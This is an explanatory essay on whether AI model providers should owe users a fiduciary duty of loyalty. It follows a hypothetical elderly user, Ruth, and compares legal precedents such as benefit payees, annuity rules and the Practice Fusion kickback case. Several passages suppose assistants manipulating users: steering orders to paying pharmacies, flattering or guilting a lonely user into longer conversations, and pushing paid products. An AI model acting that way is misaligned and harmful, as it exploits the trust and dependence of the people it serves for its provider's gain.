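The first four steps describe Ruth better than they describe most Facebook users. She relies on her assistant for food and medicine, and it has her pharmacy login and a year of her conversations.

The fifth step is the weakest because doctors and lawyers agree to act for a particular person, whereas Facebook only opens an account for her. The judges in *Hopcraft*, the car-loan case, looked for an undertaking like the one doctors and lawyers give, and did not treat vulnerability as a substitute. Balkin replies that the law has recognised new kinds of fiduciary before, and that judges or legislators can ask whether a business now plays a role similar enough to that of existing fiduciaries, so his argument is mostly about what the law should become.

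He also had a constitutional reason for choosing fiduciary law. American companies can argue that the First Amendment protects their collection and use of data as speech. But a doctor who reveals a patient's illness generally can't use that defence, though a stranger who revealed it might. If Ruth's provider were a fiduciary, it would find it harder to defend selling her secrets as free speech.

### What the duty forbids and what it allows

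According to Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, the duties of care and confidentiality require a company to keep users' data secure and share it only with companies that accept the same duties. The duty of loyalty bars the company from using the data to benefit itself at users' expense. In Balkin's view, its central obligation is not to behave like a con artist, who wins people's trust to get information and then works against them.

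Balkin would not ban targeted advertising, because it pays for free services. Jonathan Zittrain, who has worked with him on the idea, writes in *How to Exercise the Power You Didn't Ask For* (2018) that dog owners could still get ads for dog food, but the duty would rule out predatory advertising, such as promotions for payday loans. On that basis, Ruth's provider could show her an ad for a cheaper grocer, but it couldn't search its records for people who order the same tablets twice and then sell them memory supplements.

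Many ads are harder to judge than those for dog food or payday loans. An expensive hearing aid might be excellent for one person and a waste of money for her neighbour, and the word "predatory" doesn't help decide which of them should see the ad.

Balkin thinks digital companies should owe users less than doctors and lawyers owe their patients and clients. Many of these companies depend on data for their income, and social media companies want people to post as much as possible. People also expect a doctor to warn them about health risks but don't expect this from a search engine. That last difference is shrinking. Solove notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have launched features that analyse a user's medical records and give personalised advice. Someone who hands over her records will probably expect a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs.

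The theory also focuses on information, while much of Ruth's problem concerns money. Suppose her provider sends every customer's prescriptions to whichever pharmacy pays it the most. Balkin's main rule, against using people's data to their disadvantage, fits this case poorly, because the provider treats everyone alike without exploiting anyone's private information. His duty might still forbid the practice, because a fiduciary has to avoid conflicts of interest.

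### Can a company serve both its users and its shareholders?

The best-known critics of the idea are Lina Khan, who later headed the FTC, and David Pozen. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, they agree with Balkin that the harms call for legal intervention but doubt that fiduciary duties are the right kind.

Khan and Pozen's main objection is that directors who put users first would violate their duty to shareholders. Facebook and other large technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must pursue shareholders' interests. Facebook profits from addictive use, so making the site less addictive would reduce its profits. Unless legislators changed corporate law, the company would have to weaken its duty to users.

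The Washington University law professor Andrew Tuch argues in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that Khan and Pozen confuse companies with their directors. Under Balkin's proposal the company owes a duty to its users, while under Delaware law the directors owe one to the company and its shareholders. Neither the company nor its directors have to obey two conflicting fiduciary duties.

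Directors also have more freedom than the objection assumes. They may treat users well if they think this will benefit shareholders in the long run, and judges rarely second-guess them. Scholars know of only one case, outside company takeovers, in which judges faulted directors for failing to maximise profits. In that case, from 1919, Henry Ford came close to telling the court that his company was making too much money.

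Tuch's most important point is that directors must keep the company within the law, even when breaking it would be profitable. Suppose Ruth's provider could earn $10 million a year from pharmacy commissions. Its directors may take the money if the company owes users no duty of loyalty. Such a duty would make it unlawful to take the commissions without users' informed consent, so the directors could not justify doing so by citing their duty to shareholders.

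Banks already owe fiduciary duties to customers while their directors owe duties to the bank and its shareholders. Goldman Sachs, for example, managed more than $1 trillion for such customers. When the bankrupt toy retailer eToys sued Goldman over eToys's stock market launch, the court treated the bank as a fiduciary. Neither the court in its decision nor Goldman in its briefs mentioned a conflict with the directors' duties, though arguing that one existed might have helped Goldman's defence.

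This convincingly answers the legal objection, but directors who want the $10 million may still read the duty as narrowly as their lawyers allow. Tuch accepts that a company with strong interests of its own may be less likely to comply, but replies that any other regulation would face the same problem.

### Can a company be loyal if it lives off the conflict?

Khan and Pozen also argue that some businesses are too opposed to their users' interests to count as fiduciaries. A company that earns its money from ads based on people's behaviour wants as much of their data as it can get, whether or not sharing it is good for them.

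Tuch replies that the temptation to exploit people is often the reason for imposing a fiduciary duty. If a company's current practices prevent it from being loyal, it should change them. He concedes that a very strict duty could cut off some sources of income, but he doesn't expect most fiduciary duties to be that strict, because their scope is limited and clients can consent to conflicts of interest.

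That part of his answer is less helpful for dependent users. Ruth may forget what she has consented to, so a duty she can waive would protect her poorly. A stricter duty would protect her better but do more damage to the provider's business.

How much damage a duty of loyalty would do depends on how the provider is funded. A provider funded by subscriptions could give up commissions and still have an income. One funded by ads would probably have to stop using private conversations to choose which ads to show, which would make the ads less valuable. Ji and colleagues' economic model suggests that if the provider then closed its free tier, some poor users would lose an assistant that was worth having despite the ads. A duty that allowed ads but kept them separate from advice and private information would be less risky for these users.

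### Could a duty of loyalty crowd out stronger laws?

Khan and Pozen fear that fiduciary duties would make legislators complacent about the power of large platforms and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. One alternative, which Khan has examined elsewhere, is structural separation, which forbids a company from running two businesses whose interests conflict. Congress separated commercial and investment banks in this way in the 1930s. A similar rule for assistants could bar a company that offers a shopping assistant from also selling goods. This would protect Ruth from that particular conflict without anyone having to detect disloyal behaviour.

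Their fear had a basis in Balkin's own plans. In 2016 he and Zittrain proposed a "grand bargain", a federal law that would let companies choose to become information fiduciaries. In return, the law would override many state and local rules on privacy and data security. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Pozen said that under this deal the companies agree not to act like con artists, and the federal government frees them from potential liability under state law.

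That would leave Ruth worse off if her state's laws protected her better than the new duty did. But Congress could impose a duty of loyalty and leave state laws in place. Lange offers his fiduciary theory as a complement to regulation and competition policy. It is harder to prevent legislators from passing one law about disloyal companies and believing they have dealt with the matter.

### A narrower duty

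Imposing full fiduciary duties on every company that collects data could be very expensive. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a more limited duty, which would bar companies from designing digital tools or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. The duty would extend only as far as people had exposed themselves to the company. The maker of a weather app that knows a user's postcode would owe her much less than the maker of an assistant that reads her bank statements.

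The focus on design suits assistants well. Some companion apps, for example, answered a goodbye by hinting at "one more thing" to say. Under this rule, a lawyer for the users could ask why the company had built or kept a feature that held people in a conversation they were trying to leave. The lawyer would not have to show that the company had misused a particular piece of data.

Richards and Hartzog would also allow rebuttable presumptions of disloyalty, meaning that a court would treat certain practices as disloyal unless the company could show otherwise. This would help Ruth, since the company has the records and she doesn't.

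Their duty is more lenient than traditional fiduciary law in at least one case. If the pharmacy that pays Ruth's provider $3 is as cheap and reliable as any other, the provider can argue that its design doesn't conflict with her interests, but a traditional fiduciary would still owe her the $3.

Senators tried to turn the general idea into law with the Data Care Act of 2018. According to Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, the bill would have written Balkin's scholarship into the US Code, but Congress did not pass it. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* observed that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, which judges develop case by case.

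### Do assistants fit better than social media did?

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that the idea failed because it was first applied to the wrong companies, those that run social media. Fiduciary duties have always been based on a defined purpose, a real delegation of power, and vulnerability that comes from trust. People read posts and share photographs on Facebook, but they don't ask it to manage anything for them. Companies market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, which invites the kind of trust that social media lacked.

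Marks would decide each case on its facts. A judge would look at how the company markets and designs the assistant, how the assistant presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it. Cases range from systems that companies deliberately market for a fiduciary's role, such as a financial adviser's, to systems that users treat as authorities although the systems never claimed to be. What an assistant tells people can help create the duty. If Ruth's assistant says "leave your prescriptions to me, I'll look after your interests", a judge could use that against the provider even if no employee wrote the sentence.

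The provider would owe loyalty only for the tasks the assistant took on. Answering Ruth's medical questions, for example, wouldn't give the provider all of a doctor's obligations to her. But the duty would forbid the provider from taking kickbacks or exploiting emotional reliance, and the provider couldn't remove it with a standard clause in its terms of service.

Lange reaches a similar result by treating the assistant's design as an undertaking. An assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user's interests invites her to rely on it. Three factors show how strong this undertaking is: what the assistant is for, how much it encourages people to confide in it and personalise it, and how long it is meant to be used. Once the undertaking is strong enough, the provider owes all the fiduciary duties, although these duties are more demanding for a companion app than for a productivity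 tool.

However, a friendly manner is weak evidence of a promise. Good shop assistants are attentive too, and nobody thinks they have agreed to put customers before the shop. Lange's argument is stronger when the reliance is long and personal, as when an AI assistant remembers a user's illnesses for a year and offers to handle her money, which a shop assistant doesn't do. Disclaimers are another difficulty. Lange argues that fiduciary law typically enforces an undertaking even if the contract disavows it, but under English law precise contract terms can prevent a fiduciary duty from arising.

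Another objection is that software is just a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. Erickson answers that the duty would apply to the companies that design and deploy the software. He adds that a hammer doesn't give advice on every area of a person's life or adapt to her psychology.

The law often depends on what somebody intended, and it may make little sense to ask what an AI system intended. Ian Ayres and Balkin therefore describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and would judge them by objective standards, based on whether their conduct was good enough and not on the state of mind behind it. An AI system doing a fiduciary's work would be held to a fiduciary standard, so Ruth would not have to prove that her assistant meant to favour the paying pharmacy. As Marks points out, this leaves open when an AI system counts as doing such work.

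### A chatbot, a companion app and a shopping agent

These theories differ on which products would carry a duty of loyalty. The table also includes the proposal by Genasci Smith and colleagues at Stanford, who would limit the duty to agents that act on a user's behalf. Some entries are inferences from the general tests because the scholars did not address every product.

| | General chatbot | Companion app | Agent with payment access |
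|---|---|---|---|
| Balkin | Yes, if people entrust it with sensitive information | Yes | Yes |
| Lange | Yes, after months of personal use | Yes, with more demanding duties | Yes, if people use it over time |
| Marks | Depends on how it presents itself and how people rely on it | Probably | Probably, within its tasks |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | No, if it only answers questions | No, if it only talks | Yes, within its tasks |

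The general chatbot is the hardest case. Somebody who asks it to convert ounces to grams has entrusted it with almost nothing. But Lange thinks that an assistant somebody has used for months, and given custom instructions and personal details, will usually meet all three factors. The provider could therefore owe a duty to Ruth but not to her neighbour, even if both use the same product. This may be workable, because the provider can see from their accounts which of them has come to rely on it. The provider could also avoid having to distinguish between them by treating all users loyally.

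The theories disagree most about companion apps. These apps invite more trust than almost any other product, which Lange and Marks treat as a reason to impose the duty. But the Stanford proposal would not cover a user who only chats with a companion, because she has not authorised it to do anything for her.

The shopping agent is the easiest case, because Ruth has handed over both her money and the decision about how to spend it. All four theories would probably cover this case.

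### The Stanford proposal

The proposal Genasci Smith and colleagues published in August 2026 would impose four obligations on the companies that train an agent's models and those that offer it to users. Ruth's provider would have to disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and any other business relationship that could influence the agent's decisions. It couldn't steer her towards its own products or its partners' in ways that materially undermine her interests. It could use data from her errands only to carry out her instructions, unless she gave informed consent to other uses. The agent would have to get her approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

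The rule on data is stricter than the rule on steering. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare a provider that misuses data to a lawyer who trades shares using what a client told her, which is a breach even if the client loses nothing. But a provider breaks the steering rule only if the steering does material damage. A four-dollar difference in Ruth's weekly grocery bill comes to about $200 a year, which may be material for her, though a regulator might look at one bill and see only four dollars.

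The other two obligations depend on Ruth. Disclosure helps if she understands it, and Genasci Smith and colleagues agree that it isn't enough by itself. A request for approval could stop the agent from emptying her savings account, but she could also start approving requests out of habit.

The duty would apply only to tasks that an agent carries out with authority delegated by a user. The model is a 1974 US law on pensions and other employee benefits, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. For example, a firm that invests a pension fund's money and also sells office furniture to the fund can be a fiduciary when it invests but not when it sells furniture.

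Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with health care and finance, where companies already have to balance duties to patients or clients with duties to shareholders. This would cover Ruth's tablets and bills early on, but might not cover her groceries until later.

### Courts or Congress?

Genasci Smith and colleagues think imposing the duty will take a statute or regulation, while Marks thinks courts can start imposing it now. They disagree partly because they use different branches of the law.

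Genasci Smith and colleagues start from the law of agency, which covers people who act on another's behalf and under that person's control. Ruth can tell her assistant what to buy, but she has no control over the company that built it, so judges are unlikely to call the company her agent. Marks relies on judges' power to recognise a fiduciary relationship from its facts, even if it fits no established category. Both could be right. A judge might decide that Ruth's provider is not her agent but still owes her loyalty because she accepted its invitation to trust it with her medicine.

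Solove also notes that the list of fiduciary relationships is open-ended. American courts, like the English judges in *Hovenden*, can also hold outsiders liable for inducing disloyalty. In a 1965 case that Solove cites, an insurer was liable for inducing a doctor to betray a patient's confidence.

But courts can act only when somebody sues. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users can't see this kind of disloyalty and usually lose little by it, so even a statute that let them sue would not be enough. A group claim could combine thousands of small commissions, but somebody would first have to discover them. Judges also tend to rule after the harm is done, and a ruling about one companion app may leave the provider of a shopping agent unsure what it owes its users.

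A statute could cover every provider at once and let a regulator inspect them. But Congress did not pass the Data Care Act. The newer AI AGENT Act, which would forbid agents to benefit their providers at users' expense, was still a discussion draft in August 2026. So it makes sense for courts to develop the duty where they can, but not as a substitute for legislation. Marks claims only that judges need no new law "to begin".

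### Would the duty cover Ruth's evening conversations?

The duty of loyalty in the Stanford proposal probably wouldn't cover Ruth's conversations with her assistant, because she isn't authorising it to do anything when she tells it about her day. The provider could let the assistant flatter her or make her feel guilty about saying good night without breaching the duty. The rule on data might not help either, since it covers what a company learns through delegated tasks. If Ruth mentions her bad knee in conversation, the provider could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

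This gap could also weaken the duty where it does apply. Suppose the assistant brings up a $40 herbal tonic three evenings in a row, and on the fourth morning Ruth asks it to order a bottle. It buys exactly what she asked for, at a fair price. The provider can argue that the task began with her order, which left the assistant nothing to decide. A court might treat the conversations as part of the sale, but a provider with a strict duty for errands and none for conversation would have a good reason to promote products in conversation.

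Marks's and Lange's theories would cover these conversations more easily, but it is hard to work out what loyalty requires in them. A regulator can compare the prices of two pharmacies, but it can't easily tell whether an hour of talk was good for a lonely woman, since the same hour may cheer her up and earn the provider money.

A provider with a duty to serve Ruth's best interests might also start to decide what those interests are. It might end the conversation at nine because she ought to call her niece, and Ruth could reasonably resent that. Erickson discusses a similar worry about a user who wants advice on vaping. He thinks a fiduciary assistant could give the information and warn of the risks, as an adviser would, without acting as a moral authority.

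Richards and Hartzog's narrower rule seems to fit conversation better. It would forbid the provider from designing the evening talks against Ruth's interests but let her decide how long to talk and what about. It would rule out goodbye messages meant to keep her from leaving, and probably the tonic too, if the seller was paying. The provider could owe the fuller duty, including the duty to give up commissions, whenever the assistant spends her money or handles her medicine.

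Somebody would still have to prove why the assistant kept Ruth talking, and a rebuttable presumption could help. Under it, a provider that chose between versions of its assistant by minutes of use would have to show that the longer conversations were good for people like her.

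## How has the law protected dependent people from those who serve them?

A duty of loyalty for AI providers would be new, but governments have long regulated people and companies in similar positions, such as those who manage an impaired person's money, sell investments to retired people, or build software that doctors or children use. A few of the rules have measurably improved what people were sold. Others look strict, but officials barely enforce them.

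### Managing someone else's benefits

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, can send a person's money to someone else if it decides she can't manage it herself. This representative payee may be a relative, a friend or an organisation. In the 2024 fiscal year, about 5.7 million payees managed $81.4 billion for 7.7 million people, just over half of them children, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025).

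Payees must spend the money on the beneficiary's needs, such as food, housing and medical care. They must save what is left and keep records. Someone the beneficiary owes money to generally can't serve as payee. An adult can name in advance up to three people she would want as her payee. Ruth could do this now, while she can still judge whom to trust.

Most payees can't charge for their work. The exceptions are some court-appointed guardians and approved organisations. According to the Social Security Administration's *Fee-for-Service Payees*, these organisations must be public agencies or bonded nonprofits that regularly serve at least five beneficiaries. The bond insures against theft by the nonprofit's staff. It must cover at least a month's benefits plus the beneficiaries' savings, according to the copy of the regulation in LegalFix's *Section 404.2040a*.

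The Social Security Administration's *GN 00506.200 Fee Amounts* (2025) allows an approved organisation to charge a fee of 10% of the monthly payment or a fixed sum, whichever is less. For 2026 the agency set the fixed sum at $57, or $106 for some disabled people with a substance abuse disorder. The $57 limit applies to monthly payments above $570, so beyond that level an organisation earns nothing extra from a client with a larger payment.

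Many payees must also submit written accounts every year, though spouses and custodial parents are exempt. Disability rights organisations visit certain payees for the government, generally every three or four years. They can interview the beneficiary, see her home and review the payee's financial records. According to *Impact of the Representative Payee Program in 2023-2024* (2025), published by their national network, NDRN, the organisations' work affected 222,862 beneficiaries that year, about 3% of everyone with a payee.

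The system works worst when somebody reports misuse. The agency is supposed to investigate every allegation immediately, but the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Allegations of Representative Payees' Misuse of Benefits* (2023) found that 14,877 allegations from a three-year period were still pending. In a random sample of 100, staff had failed to investigate 81 properly or promptly. In 45 cases, the auditors found no sign that anybody had taken even the first steps, such as contacting the beneficiary. Staff recorded one allegation in March 2020 and had still not investigated it in July 2023, by which time the payee had received $44,474 since the alleged misuse began.

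The auditors estimated that the agency had mishandled 12,050 of the pending allegations and had continued to pay about $186 million to the payees involved. Many of those payees may have done nothing wrong. The agency reports that misuse is rare, according to a 2019 review by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. But the agency leaves most allegations uninvestigated, so it can't easily tell how common misuse is.

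Reminders might have prevented much of this backlog. The computer system alerted staff when an allegation arrived but never reminded them to finish the investigation. According to one employee, only one region asked for lists of allegations more than a year old. That region had 4 undecided allegations from 2011 to 2022, while the other nine regions averaged 5,425.

Ruth has no payee, because the agency presumes that adults can manage their own benefits unless it learns otherwise. She handed her bills to her assistant without anybody deciding that she couldn't pay them. Even if the payee rules applied, they would miss most steering. A payee's accounts might show that the payee spent $60 on groceries, but not that another shop would have charged $52. The fee limit applies only to what a payee takes from the beneficiary, so it wouldn't cover payments from a shop to the payee. In one way, though,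 an assistant should be easier to supervise than 5.7 million payees, because a single provider has records of every order the assistant places.

### Guardians who report to a court

A guardian has more power than a payee. When a court finds that an adult can't manage her affairs, it can appoint someone to make decisions about her money, her care or both. The guardian typically must file an inventory of the adult's property and then report every year. A judge can require a bond, question the spending and remove the guardian.

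Courts often don't receive these reports, or don't read them. The Texas Office of Court Administration reviewed thousands of guardianship files and found that more than 40% did not meet the reporting requirements. For *Guardianships* (2010), GAO examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. GAO's investigators also applied for guardian certification in four states under two false identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number, and met the requirements in all four.

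GAO picked the 20 cases because guardians had abused their position, so they don't show how common abuse is. In a 2016 report, GAO concluded that the extent of abuse was unknown, largely because courts lacked the data. Minnesota has gone further than most states by having guardians of property file itemised accounts online, which a central team of auditors can check.

Guardianship could take away Ruth's legal right to make her own decisions, which is a lot to lose in exchange for supervised shopping. One advantage of guardianship is that a court at least knows the arrangement exists. No public body has a list of people who, like Ruth, depend on an AI assistant.

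### Stricter duties for financial advisers

The best evidence on fiduciary duties comes from the sale of annuities. A deferred annuity is a retirement product in which the buyer's money grows for some years before she draws an income from it. Annuities are hard to compare, and the advisers who sell them earn commissions.

In the United States, many financial advisers are registered as both investment advisers and brokers, and they owe clients a federal duty of loyalty. Others are registered only as brokers. During the period economists studied, brokers had to recommend suitable products but could choose among these the ones that paid them more, although courts in some states had ruled that brokers were fiduciaries.

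Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used these differences to measure what the duty does. They compared counties on either side of state borders where brokers owed a fiduciary duty on one side only. Such counties might differ in other ways, so they used the advisers with both registrations, whose duties were the same on both sides, as a control:

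effect = (B₁ − B₀) − (D₁ − D₀)

B is the average return on annuities sold by brokers, and D is the average return on those sold by advisers with both registrations. The subscript 1 marks the side of the border where brokers are fiduciaries, and 0 marks the other side. If people on one side wanted better annuities, both averages should rise there, and the subtraction would remove that difference.

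Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated the risk-adjusted return on each of 22,472 contracts that one large company sold between 2013 and 2015. Returns averaged 2.8% a year, and the fiduciary duty raised those on brokers' sales by 0.25 percentage points. On a $100,000 annuity, that would be worth about $250 in the first year and roughly $8,600 after 20 years. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half a percentage point.

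The company offered the same annuities on both sides of the border, so the improvement came from what brokers chose to sell. Clients often couldn't tell which kind of adviser they had, and many assumed every adviser was a fiduciary. The duty still helped them, presumably because brokers knew a dissatisfied client could file a complaint or sue.

There were also about 16% fewer broker firms where the duty applied. Bhattacharya and colleagues used the whole range of annuities sold to test whether returns improved only because the duty raised costs and drove some firms out. If so, some kinds of advice should have disappeared, but no better kind should have appeared. Better advice did appear, which suggests that the duty also made bad advice less profitable. In their model, most firms that left did so because of fixed costs. When the duty only made bad advice less profitable, firms usually found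 it more profitable to improve their advice than to leave.

In simulations, stricter duties improved advice further but drove more firms out of the market. A stricter duty also worked better than banning the firms known for bad advice, because a ban does not change how the remaining firms behave. The same may be true of AI providers, since banning the worst companion app would not stop a respectable shopping assistant from taking commissions.

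The study couldn't show whether brokers steered clients towards other companies' products instead, or what happened to people who no longer had a broker nearby. A second study, *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022), examined a national rule and covered the whole market for variable annuities, whose value depends on investment funds. Insurers typically paid brokers more for selling expensive annuities, and sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

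In 2016 the Labor Department moved to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement savings. Sales of high-expense variable annuities then fell by 52%, while total variable annuity sales fell by 19%, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. The industry had warned that brokers would stop serving people with modest savings, but Egan and Ge, who studied the rule's effects, told the outlet they found no evidence of this. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, disagreed with the study's conclusion.

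Comparing sales before and after a national rule excludes other causes less reliably than comparing sales across state borders. But sales of expensive products fell much more steeply than sales of other products, as one would expect if brokers had been selling them for the commission.

### What happened to the Labor Department's rule

A federal appeals court struck down the 2016 rule in 2018, and the Labor Department issued a new one in 2024. Insurers and other industry groups sued, and two federal courts in Texas suspended the new rule before it took effect, then struck it down in March 2026. The Department of Labor (2026) removed it from the federal regulations on 18 March and announced that it had no current plans to write another. The removal took effect on 20 April, according to the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice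 Fiduciary* (2026).

The US Department of Labor has restored a 1975 test under which an adviser to a retirement plan or saver is a fiduciary only if she regularly gives individual investment advice, under a mutual understanding that it will be a primary basis for decisions. The requirement that advice be regular matters most, because many people get their most important advice once, when they leave a job and have to decide whether to move their savings out of the employer's plan. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026) notes that the Biden administration's 2024 rule would have covered such one-time decisions.

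In 2020 the department tried to bring these decisions under the old test by treating the first recommendation as the start of a regular relationship. Courts rejected that reading, and the department has now withdrawn it, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026).

An assistant that Ruth consults every evening would easily meet the requirement of regular advice, but the test covers only investment advice about retirement savings, not groceries or tablets. A similar duty would also be harder to enforce for Ruth, who would lose a few dollars at a time, than for the buyers in the border study, whose annuities were worth $119,400 on average, enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. The Labor Department tried three times from 2010 onwards to widen its definition of a fiduciary, but the 1975 test is back in force, which suggests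 that regulation alone may be an unreliable way to impose a duty of loyalty on AI providers.

### Brokers who notice that a client is in trouble

FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers, has rules written for clients who may be losing their judgment. Since 2018, firms have had to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, an adult they may call if they suspect exploitation or can't reach the client. The client can decline, and naming a contact doesn't give that person any power over the account.

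A firm may also delay a suspicious withdrawal or trade if it reasonably believes that somebody is exploiting the client. The client must be 65 or older, or a younger adult whose impairment leaves her unable to protect her own interests. The firm must start an internal review immediately and notify the trusted contact within two business days, unless it suspects that person. The delay can last 15 business days, or up to 55 with extensions if the review supports the suspicion and the firm reports the matter to the authorities.

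Since 2021, brokers have also had to turn down an inheritance from a client unless the client is a close relative or the firm approves in writing. The same rule applies to becoming the client's executor or trustee, or holding her power of attorney. The firm must assess the conflict of interest before approving. This review helps because the client's consent alone would be little protection, since a lonely client may sincerely want to leave her money to the broker who phones every week.

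FINRA enforces these rules by inspecting firms and disciplining them and their brokers. It reviewed the rules on contacts and delays in 2019 and 2020 and then allowed longer delays. The review relied largely on what firms and others said about their experience, which is much weaker evidence than the annuity studies provide.

The power to delay a payment protects clients mainly from outsiders, such as a fraudster or a nephew after their money. Neither a brokerage firm nor Ruth's provider is likely to delay a transaction because it suspects itself of wrongdoing. The inheritance rule addresses the broker's own interest, but it relies on oversight by a firm that gains nothing from the inheritance. When the provider itself collects the commission, its compliance department isn't independent in the same way.

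### Practice Fusion's alerts for doctors

The closest known precedent for an assistant that steers people for money is Practice Fusion, a company that sold software in which doctors kept patients' records. The software also showed alerts during appointments, for example to suggest a test or a treatment. In 2016 an opioid maker paid the company nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain.

The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion had promoted the deal by predicting that additional prescriptions would bring a good return, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. The government also alleged that drug companies had paid for 13 other alerts, and that they could choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, decide which patients would trigger it, and sometimes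 write the text. The alerts did not always follow accepted medical standards.

Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) reports that the settlement documents called the opioid maker "Pharma Co. X". Later that year, Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to charges that included paying Practice Fusion.

Investigators seem to have found the scheme while looking into something else. Federal prosecutors in Vermont had pursued another health records company, eClinicalWorks, for obtaining a government certification under false pretences. In 2017 they demanded documents from Practice Fusion, according to securities filings by Allscripts, which bought the company the following year. Later demands covered both its certification and possible kickbacks. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first made investigators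 suspect the alerts.

Doctors saw the alerts for years, but nothing on the screen showed who had paid for them. Investigators could find out because they had the power to demand contracts, budgets and sales pitches.

Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million. About $118.6 million of that settled civil claims, including those over the false certification, and the rest was a criminal fine and the forfeited payment. The criminal part alone was about 26 times what the opioid maker had paid it. At that ratio, a company considering the same deal would expect to lose money if it put its chance of being caught above about 4%.

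Practice Fusion also had to have an independent oversight organisation review and approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. It had to create a compliance programme, report any kickbacks it learned of at other records companies, and publish documents about its own conduct, more than 400 of which are on a public website. The settlement did not ban sponsored alerts, and the Justice Department's announcement includes no figures on whether doctors' prescribing changed afterwards.

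The Anti-Kickback Statute, which prosecutors used against Practice Fusion, makes it a crime to take payment for steering business that federal health programmes pay for, even if the patient gets suitable treatment. If Medicare pays for Ruth's tablets, her provider's $3 commission from the pharmacy might break this law too, depending on its exceptions. But no similar federal crime covers a commission on her groceries. Ruth's assistant also places the order itself, whereas Practice Fusion's alerts went to doctors, who could ignore them.

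### Children who bought things in apps

Children can't agree to charges on a parent's account, but in the early 2010s a child playing a free game on a phone or tablet could buy virtual coins or pet food with a tap. Apple asked for the parent's password but didn't tell parents that entering it allowed more purchases for 15 minutes. Google and Amazon required no password at first. When Google added one, entering it allowed purchases for 30 minutes. Each company generally kept 30% of the price, so it earned money from purchases that no parent had approved.

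The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated the charges as an unfair practice, so it did not have to show that the companies were fiduciaries or had deceived anyone. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million. Both also agreed to get the account holder's express, informed consent before charging. If parents claimed less than the minimum, the company had to pay the difference to the FTC, so it couldn't keep money just because parents hadn't noticed a charge or filled in a form.

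Amazon fought the case, but a federal judge ruled against it in 2016. The following year it dropped its appeal and began offering refunds for more than $70 million in charges.

The cases returned money to families and changed how the three largest app stores asked for consent. But an order against one company only warns its competitors and doesn't bind them, and the practice continued elsewhere. In 2022, Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million over unwanted charges in its game Fortnite, including charges by children.

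Parents found these charges by reading their bills, and thousands complained, but Ruth's bills go to the assistant. A password would also do little to protect her, because she is the account holder. The cases protected children by leaving the decision to a competent adult, but an adult who lives alone often has nobody else to make it.

### Britain's rule about outcomes

Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. They must also offer fair value, communicate clearly and provide usable support, so cancelling a product shouldn't be harder than buying it.

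The duty is broader than a fiduciary's duty of loyalty because it covers prices and customer service for everyone, whether or not they have entrusted the firm with a decision. But it is weaker on commissions, because a firm can keep one if the product is still fair value. A fiduciary would need informed consent to do so.

The FCA's 2021 guidance defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly if a firm doesn't take enough care. The cause may be poor health, an event such as bereavement, little money in reserve, or limited skills. In the FCA's 2024 survey, about half of British adults had at least one of these characteristics. The FCA expects firms to consider vulnerability when they design products, and firms also have to monitor whether vulnerable customers get results as good as other people's.

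The clearest result so far concerns GAP insurance, which car dealers often sell along with a loan. If the car is stolen, the policy covers the difference between what the owner paid for it and what her ordinary insurer pays her. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that insurers paid out only 6% of premiums in claims, and that some passed up to 70% of the premium to the dealer or other seller as commission. In early 2024, insurers with about 80% of the market agreed to stop selling the policies until they could show that they offered fair value. Some later resumed sales with changed policies.

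The FCA compared what people paid with what they received across whole companies, and dealers' commission explained much of the difference, so no customer had to prove that a dealer had misled her. A regulator could make a similar comparison for everyone whose groceries an assistant orders.

The evidence on vulnerable customers is less encouraging. In a review published in March 2025, the FCA found good practice at some firms, but others were still not properly monitoring how their vulnerable customers fared. The duty's effect is also hard to separate from other changes, such as rising interest rates, because there is no control group like the one in the annuity study.

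The duty applies to financial firms that the FCA regulates, so it wouldn't cover Ruth's groceries or her evening conversations. Customers can't sue a firm simply for breaching it, which leaves enforcement mostly to the regulator. A similar duty for assistants would also be hard to apply to conversations, because it's difficult to measure whether they do someone good.

### Why some rules worked better than others

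The rules with the best results made steering less profitable and didn't rely on clients to notice it. Under these rules, brokers sold better annuities to people who didn't know whether their broker was a fiduciary, and car buyers stopped getting one of the worst kinds of insurance, whether or not they read the small print. This is encouraging for Ruth, who may forget a warning.

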